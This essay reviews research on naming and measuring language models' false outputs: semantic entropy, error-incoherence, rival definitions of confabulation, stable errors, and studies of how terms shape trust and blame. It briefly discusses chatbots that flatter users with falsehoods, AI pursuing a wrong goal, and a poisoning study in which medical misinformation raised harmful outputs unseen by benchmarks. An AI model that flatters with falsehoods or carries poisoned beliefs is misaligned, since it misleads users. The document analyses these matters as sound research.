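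These results come from 2023 models. The researchers withheld the reference passages that normally accompany some of the questions, because with them the models made too few mistakes to study. The tests also counted every wrong answer, including those a model repeats consistently, which the method can't be expected to catch. The researchers infer from the method's success that unstable errors were a main category of mistakes, which seems fair for those models and questions.

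Generating ten answers to every question takes a lot of computation. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes, a 2024 successor that Jannik Kossen and colleagues designed to use less computation while keeping most of the quality. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts semantic entropy to individual claims by sorting 25 new answers according to whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. If all 25 contradict the claim, they form one group and the entropy is 0, the same as if all 25 had supported it.

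### Incoherence as a share of error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherence" for something that requires knowing the right answer. They want to know whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically, and they borrow a standard way of dividing up error:

error = bias² + variance.

A bathroom scale has bias if it always reads two kilos too high, and variance if its readings scatter around the true weight. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the error, so it is 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake and 1 for a model whose errors come entirely from variance.

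The ten answers about the bridge show how this differs from semantic entropy. Here the dates are treated as options in a multiple-choice question, and error is measured by squared differences, one of three versions that Hägele and colleagues tried. Each answer is written as a 1 for the chosen date and a 0 for every other date. A right answer has an error of 0. A wrong answer has an error of 2, because it has a 0 for the right date and a 1 for a wrong one. The table also covers the case where the right date is a fourth option, 1930, which the model never chose.

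| Answers | Right date | Semantic entropy | Average error | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split 5, 3 and 2 | 1932 (the five) | 1.03 | 1 | 0.62 | 62% |
| Split 5, 3 and 2 | 1930 (none) | 1.03 | 2 | 0.62 | 31% |
| All ten say 1936 | 1930 (none) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The variance is the same in the first two rows because the answers are equally scattered. Its share is smaller in the second because the answers are also further from the truth.

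Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. If a better model cuts the average error from 2 to 0.5 and the variance from 0.6 to 0.3, its error-incoherence doubles from 30% to 60%. Larger models can therefore be "more incoherent" even when they are more accurate and their answers vary less.

Hägele and colleagues generally collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge and software repairs. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning. This is partly because models reason longer about harder questions, but the same pattern appeared among answers to a single question. Answers with longer reasoning were about as accurate as those with shorter reasoning, but more of their error came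 from variance.

Giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence, except with Sonnet 4. So the results don't show that longer reasoning makes a model erratic. An unusually long chain of reasoning may instead be a sign that the model has run into difficulty, although the experiments don't establish the mechanism.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard general-knowledge questions. The share of their error due to variance fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. Averaging several outputs reduced the variance roughly in proportion to the number of outputs but left the bias unchanged. A chatbot that averaged many attempts before replying would therefore seem more coherent but still repeat the model's consistent mistakes.

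Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems on complex tasks to fail in ways that look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. They add that badly specified training objectives could make bias dominate instead.

### Two opposite uses of "confabulation"

Farquhar and colleagues call a wrong answer a confabulation if it is arbitrary, meaning it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude systematic failures of reasoning, lies told for a reward, and answers that are consistently wrong because of false training data. Kim and colleagues, writing in October 2026, use the same word for errors that persist whatever the tester changes. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers, and Kim's doesn't cite Farquhar's.

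Kim's group start with questions that a model gets wrong. They then rephrase each question, change the instructions and vary the randomness, without adding hints. If any of these changes produces the right answer, they call the original error a *semantic illusion*, after the mistake people make about Moses and the Ark. If none does, they call the error a *confabulation*, unless the model says at least once that it is unsure. They count those cases as *expressed uncertainty*, not as hallucinations.

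| What a model does, never saying it is unsure | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gives various answers, some of them right | Confabulation, when wrong | Semantic illusion |
| Gives various answers, none of them right | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Gives the same wrong answer however the tester asks | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

The sotorasib answer, the 2024 paper's example of a confabulation, is therefore a semantic illusion in the 2026 paper. A popular misconception that a model always repeats is a confabulation under the 2026 definition but not the 2024 one. Under both definitions, a made-up birthday is a confabulation if the model gives a different wrong date every time.

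Both groups connect confabulation with missing knowledge, as clinicians connect it with gaps in memory, but one group looks for inconsistent answers and the other for consistent ones. Neither is a reliable sign of missing knowledge. A model that gives the right variant half the time has some information about sotorasib, and de Boer and colleagues point out that a model that always repeats a misconception may be misinformed.

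Kim's group tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on factual questions. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When the instructions also invited "I don't know" as an answer, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. So for most of the confabulations, the model would express uncertainty if invited to. But a single expression of uncertainty under any condition is enough to count, so the model may still give the false answer most of the time.

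Kim's group count an error as a semantic illusion if the model answers even one paraphrase of the question correctly, and they take this to show that the knowledge is accessible. For a typical illusion, the model answered only 13–17% of the paraphrases correctly. That rate is too high to be luck when a question has many possible answers, but a model that got only one paraphrase in thirty right may have guessed.

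The categories do predict which errors are easy to correct. Correction methods that rely on uncertainty estimates fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 2–4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations. The seven uncertainty-based detectors also gave their highest average scores to expressed uncertainty, where the model had already warned the user. When the model was free to say "I don't know", they missed half of the remaining confabulations, although the detectors varied widely and there were few such cases.

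### Falsehoods that stay the same

Suppose a chatbot always says that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. It denies the opposite, gives the two claims probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and explains the matter in well-organised paragraphs. Its statements are coherent in all four ways, but the claim is still false. *HalluScan* goes too far in treating low semantic entropy as a sign of factual grounding, because agreement among a model's answers shows only which answer the model tends to give.

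*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that when a model hallucinated, its sampled answers to the question all had the same meaning in 39% of cases on a set of ambiguous questions and up to 99% on financial summaries. Semantic entropy is 0 in all these cases. Token probabilities still helped somewhat to detect the errors, because on six of the seven datasets models tended to give their words lower probabilities when they were wrong. But between 21% and 56% of these stable errors looked more certain than the typical correct answer with a single meaning.

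In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it can give the right answer. They selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then placed them in two new settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, a student called Bob, who only needs to pass, answers questions from a cleverer student called Alice.

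Some answers became wrong. The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and by semantic entropy. For each measure they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and 10–40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. Models trained to follow instructions did worse. In the child's setting, about a fifth of the errors made by Mistral, a small open model, had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of those made by its instruction-trained version had a probability of at least 0.9.

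The certain errors also overlapped between the two settings more than chance would explain. For Mistral on trivia questions, the overlap was 28%, against 5% for randomly chosen errors. The story about Bob may prompt a model to make mistakes, since a weaker student could well get some answers wrong, but the child's request contains no such cue.

A model repeats these errors when the tester repeats the prompt, but its answers change with the setting. Semantic entropy computed from a single prompt therefore misses them, though a tester who also varied the wording could find many of them. The experiment excludes, by design, errors where the model also answers wrongly in ordinary conditions.

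Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) include those in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They call an error *self-consistent* if the model's most probable answer is wrong and fifteen sampled answers all mean the same thing as that answer. On science and trivia questions, other errors became much rarer as models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. This fits Hägele's finding that variance accounts for a smaller share of the error on easy questions in larger models, if simple recall questions count as easy.

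Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 on unstable errors but only 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent ones. In most tests on self-consistent errors, it tended to rate the wrong answers as more certain than the right ones. That is almost inevitable, because Tan's group selected errors with no variation, while some correct answers do vary. Other methods also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of question scored 0.86–0.96 on unstable errors and 0.75–0.86 on self-consistent ones.

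A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. When Tan's group added a probe that read another model's activations as it processed the answer, the scores on self-consistent errors rose to 0.81–0.93. The small overlap suggests that most of these errors aren't misconceptions that every model has learned, although it may also be small because the larger model knows more. If two models have learned the same falsehood from the same popular websites, they will both give it consistently, and their answers will agree.

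## Can plain terms such as "error" and "guess" replace the mental ones?

When two models repeat the same falsehood, their answers are coherent but wrong. Pantsar and Fabry suspect that "wrong" is all anyone needs to say. They note that critics of "hallucination" proposed "confabulation", and that critics of both then proposed "bullshit". They reject all three with their test for metaphors and, instead of offering a fourth, suggest "factually incorrect", "inaccurate", "undesired" or "wrong". They admit that these words are unexciting, but ask anyone who prefers a metaphor to explain what it adds.

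"Incorrect" can replace "hallucination" when a writer means only that a statement is wrong. Under one definition that Maleki and colleagues collected, AI hallucination occurs when ChatGPT's information "may not always be correct", and the plain word covers that. Another definition in the same review covers answers that a system fabricates because its data are insufficient. Calling those answers "incorrect" would leave out the cause.

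### Is it only a matter of words?

Pantsar and Fabry expect the objection that this is mere language use, and that a metaphor does no harm if some people find it illuminating. They worry that readers will take the words literally, and they answer that metaphors also direct research. They cite work by Diego Fernandez-Duque and Mark Johnson on how metaphors for attention influence what psychologists study and what they count as evidence. If attention is a spotlight, for example, it makes sense to ask how wide the beam is. But this influence may be good. Someone who thinks of false output as confabulation will look for a sign that the model lacks a fact, and that search turned out to be worthwhile.

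They also fear that people who get used to saying chatbots hallucinate will gradually become worse at telling people and programs apart, but they give no data for this prediction.

The other objection is that the mental terms are only folk concepts, so specialists' disagreement about them doesn't matter. Pantsar and Fabry doubt that ordinary people agree either, and add that scholars shouldn't rely on an everyday notion when a more precise one is available. But "wrong" and "error" are everyday words too, and specialists use "error" in several ways. For some software engineers, it is a flaw in how a program was developed. For engineers who study reliability, it is a wrong internal state that may lead to a visible failure, and for statisticians, it is the distance between an estimate and the true value. If disagreement among specialists disqualifies "hallucination", it ought to count a little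 against "error". The misunderstandings are less serious, though, because "error" doesn't suggest that a chatbot perceives things that aren't there.

### An error by which standard?

Pantsar and Fabry find "error" misleading. They use it for a general flaw in a program's development, and "bug" for a failure to run as the programmers intended. They think a false answer is usually neither, so they prefer "issue", which covers any problem in developing or using software. But a slow reply is also an issue, so readers learn very little from the word about what happened.

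"Factually incorrect" describes a sentence, which a reader can check against the facts. "Error" usually also implies that the sentence fell short of some standard. Pantsar and Fabry list three aims of post-training: fluent language, accurate answers and no harmful content. An invented citation meets the aim of fluency but not that of accuracy.

An invented citation need not be an error by the standard of the pretraining objective, which scores the probabilities a model gives to its training texts and doesn't pass or fail any single output. Suppose a model in training reaches an obituary that gives the birthday of a man no earlier document mentioned. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss on that date is −ln(1/365), or 5.90. If a second model gives nine-tenths of its probability to the words "an unknown date" and divides the rest evenly among the dates, its loss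 is −ln(0.1/365), or 8.20. The second model has the higher loss, even though it would write "an unknown date" nine times out of ten, while the first would write a wrong date 364 times out of 365. De Boer and colleagues make a similar point when they write that errors in machines and minds are "features of systems built to predict and explain".

A product's advertised purpose sets a different standard. Woolworths, Australia's largest supermarket chain, has promoted its assistant Olive as trusted and convenient, but warns users when they open it that it may make mistakes. The University of Sydney's *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (2026) argues that this warning is hard to reconcile with the advertising, since customers can reasonably expect accurate information. Olive got some prices wrong, and by the standard of the advertising those were errors. But the company sets this standard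 itself. If Woolworths relabelled Olive as entertainment, the same wrong prices would no longer fall short of anything it had promised.

The user's question may be a better guide to what counts as an error. Schwartz asked for precedents he could cite, so *Varghese* was useless to him. The same text would have suited a novelist who wanted a realistic citation for an imaginary lawsuit. But a standard based on what users want can go too far. *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce* defines hallucination to include content that "deviates from user expectations". Under that definition, if a customer expects a refund and the chatbot correctly replies that the deadline has passed, the reply is a hallucination.

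### What is a chatbot for?

Perhaps the standard for error comes from the thing itself. We say that a heart has failed when it stops pumping, and this doesn't depend on an advertisement or an intention. On Larry Wright's account, pumping is a heart's function because it explains why hearts are there, so it remains the function even when a heart can't pump. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with reorienting the debate and treats much of the next twenty years' work as a refinement of it.

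Routledge used this account to argue that sounding human isn't a chatbot's only function. Applied to error, the account gives different results for the pretrained model and the commercial chatbot. The pretrained model's parameters have their values because those values made the training texts more probable, so they fulfil their function when they generate a plausible docket number. The commercial chatbot is there partly because it is often right, so *Varghese* was a failure of the product even though the pretrained model had fulfilled its function.

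Wright's account can also have unwelcome implications. A fruit machine is in the pub because it takes in more money than it pays out, so taking money is its function, even if the sign on the front advertises prizes. Similarly, if a chatbot stays on the market partly because people enjoy hearing that they are right, flattery is one of its functions, and a flattering falsehood isn't a malfunction. Someone who still wants to call it an error needs a standard from outside the system, such as consumer law or the user's interest in the truth.

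Once there is a standard, we can call a statement an "error" without deciding who is at fault. Indicator's *35 notable AI fails from 2025* says that responsibility may lie with the developers, the users or the people who wrote the training data. A word that blamed the model would discourage people from asking who was responsible.

### Guesses and bad inferences

"Guess" is more informative than "error" because it describes how an answer came about. The word fits Kalai's argument about rewards for guessing, which Notebookcheck also reports, and suggests the same remedy. It covers lucky answers as well as wrong ones, which is appropriate if the purpose is to describe where answers come from.

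A pupil who guesses in an exam usually knows that she is guessing, and could have left the answer blank. "Guess" therefore suggests some awareness of one's own ignorance. In a weaker sense that requires no awareness, software guesses whenever it picks a token at random from the probable ones, but then even a correct answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, counts as a guess.

A more useful definition, between these, would count an answer as a guess if the model's probability is spread over several incompatible answers and the text gives only one. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays for one man would probably qualify, and semantic entropy roughly measures this spread. The definition doesn't require awareness. It leaves out the misconception that a model states with a probability of 0.95 and many of the high-certainty errors that Simhi's group found, so "guess" is a good name for only one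 kind of false output.

Kristoffer Nielbo and Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggest replacing "hallucination" with terms from logic, according to Aarhus University's *New article discusses how we label false responses from AI-models*. Their suggestions are "non sequitur", a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises, and "hasty generalization". They think such terms are more precise and less stigmatising. They concede that "non sequitur" doesn't cover every false response, according to Maleki's review. For example, a chatbot that gives a wrong birthday may not have drawn a conclusion from anything.

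### Words about sources

"Ungrounded" and "unfaithful" describe how a statement relates to a source, not the model's state of mind. An ungrounded statement lacks a source's support, while an unfaithful one departs from the source. Either kind of statement can still be true. The translation that added "large" to its description of the creek, an extrinsic hallucination in Ji's terms, was unfaithful to the Spanish even if the creek was large.

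The opposite case is a falsehood that a system copies correctly. *New sources of inaccuracy* gives the example of Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above some search results, which cited an April Fool's satire as fact. The summary was in one sense well grounded, but its source was a joke, so asking the software to stay closer to that source would not have prevented the mistake.

A link to a source doesn't prove that the source supports the statement. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites an article by Varun Magesh and colleagues (2025), who found that legal research tools hallucinate at rates of 17–33% even though they retrieve documents before answering. The library also quotes a court rule that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The rule requires a check for fabrication and a check for falsification, and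 describes both in words that lawyers understand.

These words work less well when a chatbot answers without a document. Its training data may support what it says, but an outsider usually can't search that data. "Ungrounded" might then mean that no training document supports the claim, or only that the chatbot didn't cite one.

### Parrots

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called a language model a *stochastic parrot*, meaning that it strings together forms of words from its training data according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. "Parroting" therefore describes everything a model writes. In the mailing-list message *AI Hallucination Cases*, Ladkin (2025) quotes a reader's summary of a later book that Bender co-wrote. According to that summary, the entire purpose of these models is to make things up from weighted averages of training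 data. We would still need another word for the false parts, as we would with "bullshit" on Hicks's view.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" also describes invention poorly. A parrot repeats what it has heard, which fairly describes a model that reproduces a popular misconception. But *Varghese* wasn't in the training data, so nearly all of the explanation has to come from the word "stochastic". And "without reference to meaning" is a claim about what happens inside the model. The truth directions that researchers have found in large models don't refute that claim, but they make it harder to assume. "Parrot" is therefore not a neutral choice for a writer who wants to avoid commitments about the model's mind.

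### Errors and irregularities

Most of these proposals treat false outputs as departures from the facts or from a source. Ariso and Bannister (2025), in *'AI lost the prompt!'*, object that nobody had yet applied the distinction between errors and irregularities that Ludwig Wittgenstein draws in *On Certainty*.

For Wittgenstein, a mistake fits in with other things the person gets right. If a friend says a bridge opened in 1934 when it opened in 1932, we can correct her, and we have some idea how she went wrong. If she says instead that she has lived for years in a city where she has never set foot, Wittgenstein would consider this more like a mental disturbance than a mistake. Where we live is normally a *certainty*, something we don't check because so much of our checking depends on it. When a statement contradicts a certainty, we may not know how to correct the speaker or even what she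 means.

Chatbots provide examples of both. The Howling Infinite blog post *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* describes one that denied in 2026 that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York, and later attributed this to "an older baseline". That explanation may or may not be true, but the error is easy to understand, since anyone who had missed a year of news might make it. Olive's remarks about its mother are closer to an irregularity. A cashier who says her mother lives in Perth might be wrong about the address, but when Olive says the same thing there is no address to correct, because software has no mother.

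Ariso and Bannister want any replacement for "hallucination" to cover both errors and irregularities, which is a reason against using "error" alone. Their title phrase, "AI lost the prompt", plays on "lost the plot", said of someone who has stopped making sense. They don't claim to have settled the debate over terms, but they suggest that the most trustworthy systems may be those that recognise the limits of their knowledge. "Recognise" is itself a mental word unless it means something like declining to answer.

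"Lost the prompt" suits an assistant that turns from groceries to its mother, but not *Varghese*, because ChatGPT followed Schwartz's prompts too closely. The phrase also assumes that the prompt gave the model enough to follow. Notebookcheck describes a study, "Mind the Gap", that compared more than 13,000 conversations between people with 1,357 between people and chatbots. People wrote shorter, less grammatical messages to the chatbots, which may leave a model with more than one reasonable way to interpret the question.

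### Can anyone draw the line?

Whether a statement is incomprehensible depends on what the reader knows. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* mentions an AI system that inferred that lying down for a scan was a risk factor for COVID-19. This might sound like nonsense to a patient. But hospitals often scan very ill patients lying down, so posture and severe illness would tend to occur together in the images. Someone who knows this can recognize the inference as a familiar confusion of correlation with cause. Similarly, a program that can write a decent essay on Kant but counts three Ds in DEEPSEEK is baffling until one learns that it receives the name as tokens rather than individual letters.

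Ariso and Bannister define irregularities as incomprehensible to users, so a user and an engineer could classify the same sentence differently and both be right. Their distinction may describe a conversation well, but the engineer can't use it to decide what sort of failure to look for.

Whether someone can be mistaken also depends on the circumstances, as Wittgenstein knew. Normally nobody can be mistaken about having two hands, but a patient who wakes up in bandages after an operation can. Olive's remarks about its mother would be less puzzling if a copywriter had written them to make the assistant sound friendly. And if a user asks a chatbot to play a homesick sailor, remarks about its mother are what the user wanted.

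*Varghese* fits neither category comfortably. A lawyer could understand the citation, so it wasn't an irregularity. But it is hard to see how a person could write a judicial opinion for a nonexistent case by mistake. If a person had written one, we would suspect fraud, which is neither an error nor an irregularity in Wittgenstein's sense.

The term "irregularity", meant to replace "hallucination", also brings in ideas from a debate about delusion. *Delusion Formation through Uncertainty and Possibility-blindness* (Ariso, 2019) discusses scholars who compared delusions to certainties, and critics who replied that delusions clash with certainties and so can't be understood. The argument about chatbots is much the same.

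Researchers could find out how far people agree on the distinction by asking annotators whether they can see how an app went wrong. They could add this question to a study like *My AI is lying to me*, which started from 3 million reviews of 90 mobile apps, picked out 20,000 that seemed to report hallucinations, and had 1,000 of them annotated by hand. They would have to allow for selection, because strange answers make better stories and so are more likely to be reported. Sarkar (2025) argues that such "stupid AI answers" have become a spectacle, and advises researchers not to use them as rhetorical devices because they can distract from genuine risks. Shoppers become wary when a chatbot mentions its mother, but they have no such warning when it gives a wrong price.

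### Different failures and different repairs

A developer could accept all of Pantsar and Fabry's objections to mental metaphors and still find "factually incorrect" too broad. The term covers an invented case, a date miscopied from a document and a former mayor named as the current one, which call for different remedies. Training the model to decline may prevent the invented case, software can check the date against the document, and a search for recent news can correct the mayor's name. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* also lists ambiguous prompts, conflicting context and manipulated inputs as causes of hallucination, and reports that none of the usual remedies is enough by itself. It describes work by Alber and colleagues, who added a small amount of medical misinformation to a model's training data. Harmful outputs increased, but scores on standard tests hardly changed, so counting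 wrong answers on those tests would have missed the problem.

Medical imaging shows why specialists want finer distinctions. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* says that earlier studies didn't separate hallucinations from general inaccuracies, and that interest in stricter definitions grew as generative models made fabricated content more likely. A scan that is slightly too dark and a scan with an invented tumour are both inaccurate, but only the invented tumour could lead to unnecessary surgery.

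This objection shows that one plain word can't cover everything, but not that the finer distinctions need mental words, since "nonexistent case", "miscopied date" and "outdated name" are plain too. Charlotin's database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, keeps the popular word in its title. It listed 2,184 cases by October 2026, according to Vaquill AI (2026). Its entry for *Mata* is more specific, with ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. These separate counts are more useful to a judge than a total of eighteen hallucinations. (Castel listed six nonexistent decisions in the brief, so Charlotin may also be counting cases cited inside the invented opinions.)

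Detailed lists of errors don't always avoid mental language, however. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* sorts an AI system's mistakes into seven kinds, and uses "hallucination error" for data that the system wrongly reports as coming from a source. "Invented data" would work as well. Another kind, "comprehension error", is for cases where the system misunderstood an article, and the term implies that it understands the other articles. "Misreported finding" would describe the same output without that implication.

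Plain descriptions of this kind also don't identify the cause. A developer can't tell from "nonexistent case" whether the model lacked information, combined two real cases or followed a leading prompt. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* reports a study that associated more than 64% of the hallucinations it identified with limits of reasoning, not gaps in knowledge. As the review cautions, this figure comes from one study and one dataset. If it is roughly right for a hospital's own system, adding medical textbooks to the training data would leave most of that system's false answers uncorrected.

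## Does the choice of word change what people believe or do?

Many critics of "hallucination" think that a bad name leads developers to the wrong fixes, and they predict that it will also harm the public, customers and patients. Experiments could test most of these predictions.

### What the critics predict

Bergstrom and Ogbunu (2023) call the words people use for AI's mistakes "critically important" and fear that the flaws will become too big to fix before anyone has the right words for them. Smith and colleagues, who favour "confabulation", expect a more precise metaphor to improve understanding among researchers and the public. Hicks, Humphries and Slater, who favour "bullshit", argue in Scientific American that the choice affects public understanding, how human a chatbot seems, and who gets the blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of risks,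 adds that words borrowed from human psychology can lead people to assume a system has a mind.

These writers disagree about the right word but agree that readers draw conclusions from it. Research outside AI gives this some support. In experiments cited in *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025), people who thought of crime as a virus infecting their city were more likely to favour rehabilitation over punishment than people who thought of it as a beast preying on the city. But people already know what to do about a virus or a beast, whereas "confabulation" is unlikely to suggest a remedy to readers who have to look it up.

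### Trust in products with human-like descriptions

Researchers could test the effect of word choice cheaply by showing two groups the same false answer, telling one group that the chatbot hallucinated and the other that it made an error, and then measuring trust, blame and whether people check its answers. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment comparing "hallucination" with any of its rivals. The closest experiments vary other psychological terms or the mistake itself.

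Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested whether human-like descriptions make people trust a product more. They invented sixteen products, in eight pairs of the same type, such as two legal advisers or two drone systems, and wrote two short pitches for each product. One pitch used human-like language, such as saying that the system knows, decides or tells the user something, and the other avoided it. Each participant saw the human-like pitch for one product in a pair and the plain pitch for the other, then chose which product to trust. The researchers randomly chose which product got the human-like pitch, so any difference in the products' general appeal should cancel out.

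Two studies had 954 participants in total. When asked which product they would trust for their own use, participants chose the human-like description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times, or 51% to 49%. They split almost identically when asked which would give its users better output. Neither difference is statistically significant. (The paper gives a p-value of .09 for the second question, but its χ² of 1.63 corresponds to about .20.) Assuming the choices are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 51% figure is 49.6% to 52.4%. So any general preference for human-like descriptions, at least among these products, is probably small.

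Some types of product differed from the average. For personal assistants, participants picked the human-like version in 56% of choices about personal trust in both studies, although the second study used a different kind of human-like language. For drones, the figure was 43% in the first study and just under 50% in the second. Five of the 32 comparisons between product pairs were significant, while chance alone would produce one or two. In their comments, participants mostly wrote about the task and what could go wrong. One preferred a recommender system for hobbies to one for money because the stakes were lower.

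This result is useful, partly because the researchers had no obvious reason to want it. One of them, Emily Bender, helped to coin "stochastic parrot", and their paper opens with a list of the dangers of human-like descriptions. But the products in the study were imaginary and hadn't made any mistakes. Describing a success in mental terms, as in "the system understands your question", might raise trust. If the system fails and we say it "hallucinated", that might lower trust or make the failure sound forgivable. We can't tell which from an average over descriptions of working products.

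### What people compare AI to

Unlike Inie's group, which gave people the descriptions, Cheng's group asked people for their own. They recruited 12,933 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024, about a thousand in each of twelve months, and asked them for the best metaphor for how AI works. After removing answers that looked machine-written, they had 11,790 metaphors and sorted most of them into twenty categories. The largest were tools and brains, at about 10% each, followed by search engines at 9%. Only 57 people, or 0.5%, compared AI to a thief.

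The researchers measured how human-like a metaphor was by using a language model to compare the probability of "he" or "she" with that of "it" in the same sentence. "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. Automatic scores for warmth rose by 41%, while those for competence fell by 8%. People compared AI more often to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer or a search engine.

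The metaphors also helped predict trust. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how much someone used AI explained 12% of the differences in trust between participants. The twenty groups of metaphor explained another 3%, and the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence explained a further 6%. Cheng and colleagues advise designers and business leaders to watch their figurative language, because it may affect how people use AI. Their data can't support that advice, as they partly acknowledge when they warn against causal conclusions. A person may trust a chatbot because she thinks of it as a friend, or she may call it a friend because it has been helpful.

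None of the twenty groups is about hallucinating, confabulating or bullshitting. One participant compared AI to an uncle who is right half the time and has a lot to say without understanding the context, which is close to Frankfurt's bullshitter. The question was about how AI works, not how it fails, so the survey doesn't show that people reject these words. But it suggests that "hallucination" is only a small part of how people picture AI. If so, replacing the word may not change that picture much.

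There is better evidence that presentation can change beliefs about minds. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 470 people. Those who watched a video presenting language models as companions credited them with more developed thoughts and feelings than the other participants did. This supports part of the critics' worry, since a short message can make a model seem more like a person. But a video about companionship is a much stronger message than one word in a news report about a wrong answer. Videos presenting the models as machines or tools changed people's attitudes but not their beliefs about the models' mental capacities, so plain language may do less than its supporters hope to remove the idea of a mind.

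### Suspicion and checking

*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) deals more directly with false output. In this preregistered study, 162 people considered a chatbot's apologies for different kinds of mistake, and were more willing to use the chatbot again after a factual error than after a hallucination. The researchers coded 17.5% of the comments on the hallucination as expressing distrust, against 9.2% of those on the factual error. The study varied the mistake and not its name, so it can't show whether the word "hallucination" is itself more alarming. Inventing something may be a worse mistake than giving an out-of-date fact. People were also more likely to attribute the factual error to the user's own input (11.8% of comments, against 4.1%), which would give them less reason to blame the chatbot.

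An experiment on the effect of these names should measure scepticism, verification and reliance, because someone can become suspicious of an answer and still use it without checking. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier experiments by which of the three they measured.

A better name for a model's false statements would hardly have helped one lawyer who filed a brief containing them. He already knew what was wrong with his first draft, and he needed to check the quotations against the cases. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes how his clerk found made-up quotations in that draft, and how he asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it through. Judge Jerry Edwards, who fined him $1,000, found seven quotations that were missing from the decisions cited or misrepresented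 them.

### Who gets the blame?

The claim that "hallucination" protects companies is also testable. YouGov, a polling firm, asked more than 18,000 consumers in 17 markets who is most to blame when a chatbot gives inaccurate information. Of these, 54% chose the company using the chatbot, 26% the developer and 3% the customer. With this plain wording, then, about four in five blamed a company. To test the claim, researchers would need to ask similar people the same question about a chatbot that "hallucinates" and see whether that share falls.

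It might. According to the 2026 overview of risks, Petersen and Almor found that describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument changes how people divide responsibility for harm between the system and its creators. "Hallucinate", "confabulate", "bullshit" and "make an error" all make the chatbot the subject of a verb, which is a step towards describing it as an agent. The grammar of the sentence may therefore affect how people assign responsibility more than the choice among these words does. For example, "the company's chatbot gave customers false prices" mentions the company, while "the chatbot erred" leaves it out.

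In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by how responsible each is in scenarios such as one where a restaurant's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours and a customer arrives to find it closed. Researchers could use this measure to test the effect of word choice by keeping the scenario the same and changing only the word for the chatbot's false statement.

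Calling false statements hallucinations doesn't seem to have protected companies in court. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* uses the word and reports that courts hold businesses liable for what their chatbots tell customers. We can learn little from this about customers who accept "hallucination" as an excuse and never complain.

### Does the name misdirect repairs?

Hicks and colleagues associated "hallucination" with attempts to fix chatbots by connecting them to databases. But Fisher, who writes of mindless bullshitting, recommended the same fix, and Kalai and colleagues, whose paper has "hallucinate" in its title, proposed a different one.

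A subtler effect on research is harder to rule out. The overview describes work by Ibrahim and Cheng, who measured human-like language in the abstracts of computer science papers and found it increasingly common. They worry that it narrows the range of approaches researchers consider. Showing that researchers missed an idea because of this language would take a different kind of study than counting sentences.

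### The stigma argument

Psychiatrists object that readers who understand language models perfectly well could still think a little less of people who hear voices after seeing "hallucination" in many articles about unreliable software. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo argued against the word in 2023 and proposed terms from logic instead. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, warn that it can stigmatise people who have hallucinations, and also AI systems, which seems a lesser concern. They prefer "AI misinformation".

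In his exchange with Teva Brender, Thornton proposed "confabulation", but that is also a clinical word and could move the stigma to people with dementia or brain injuries. Few people know the word now, which might limit the harm, but it would become widely known if it replaced "hallucination" in headlines.

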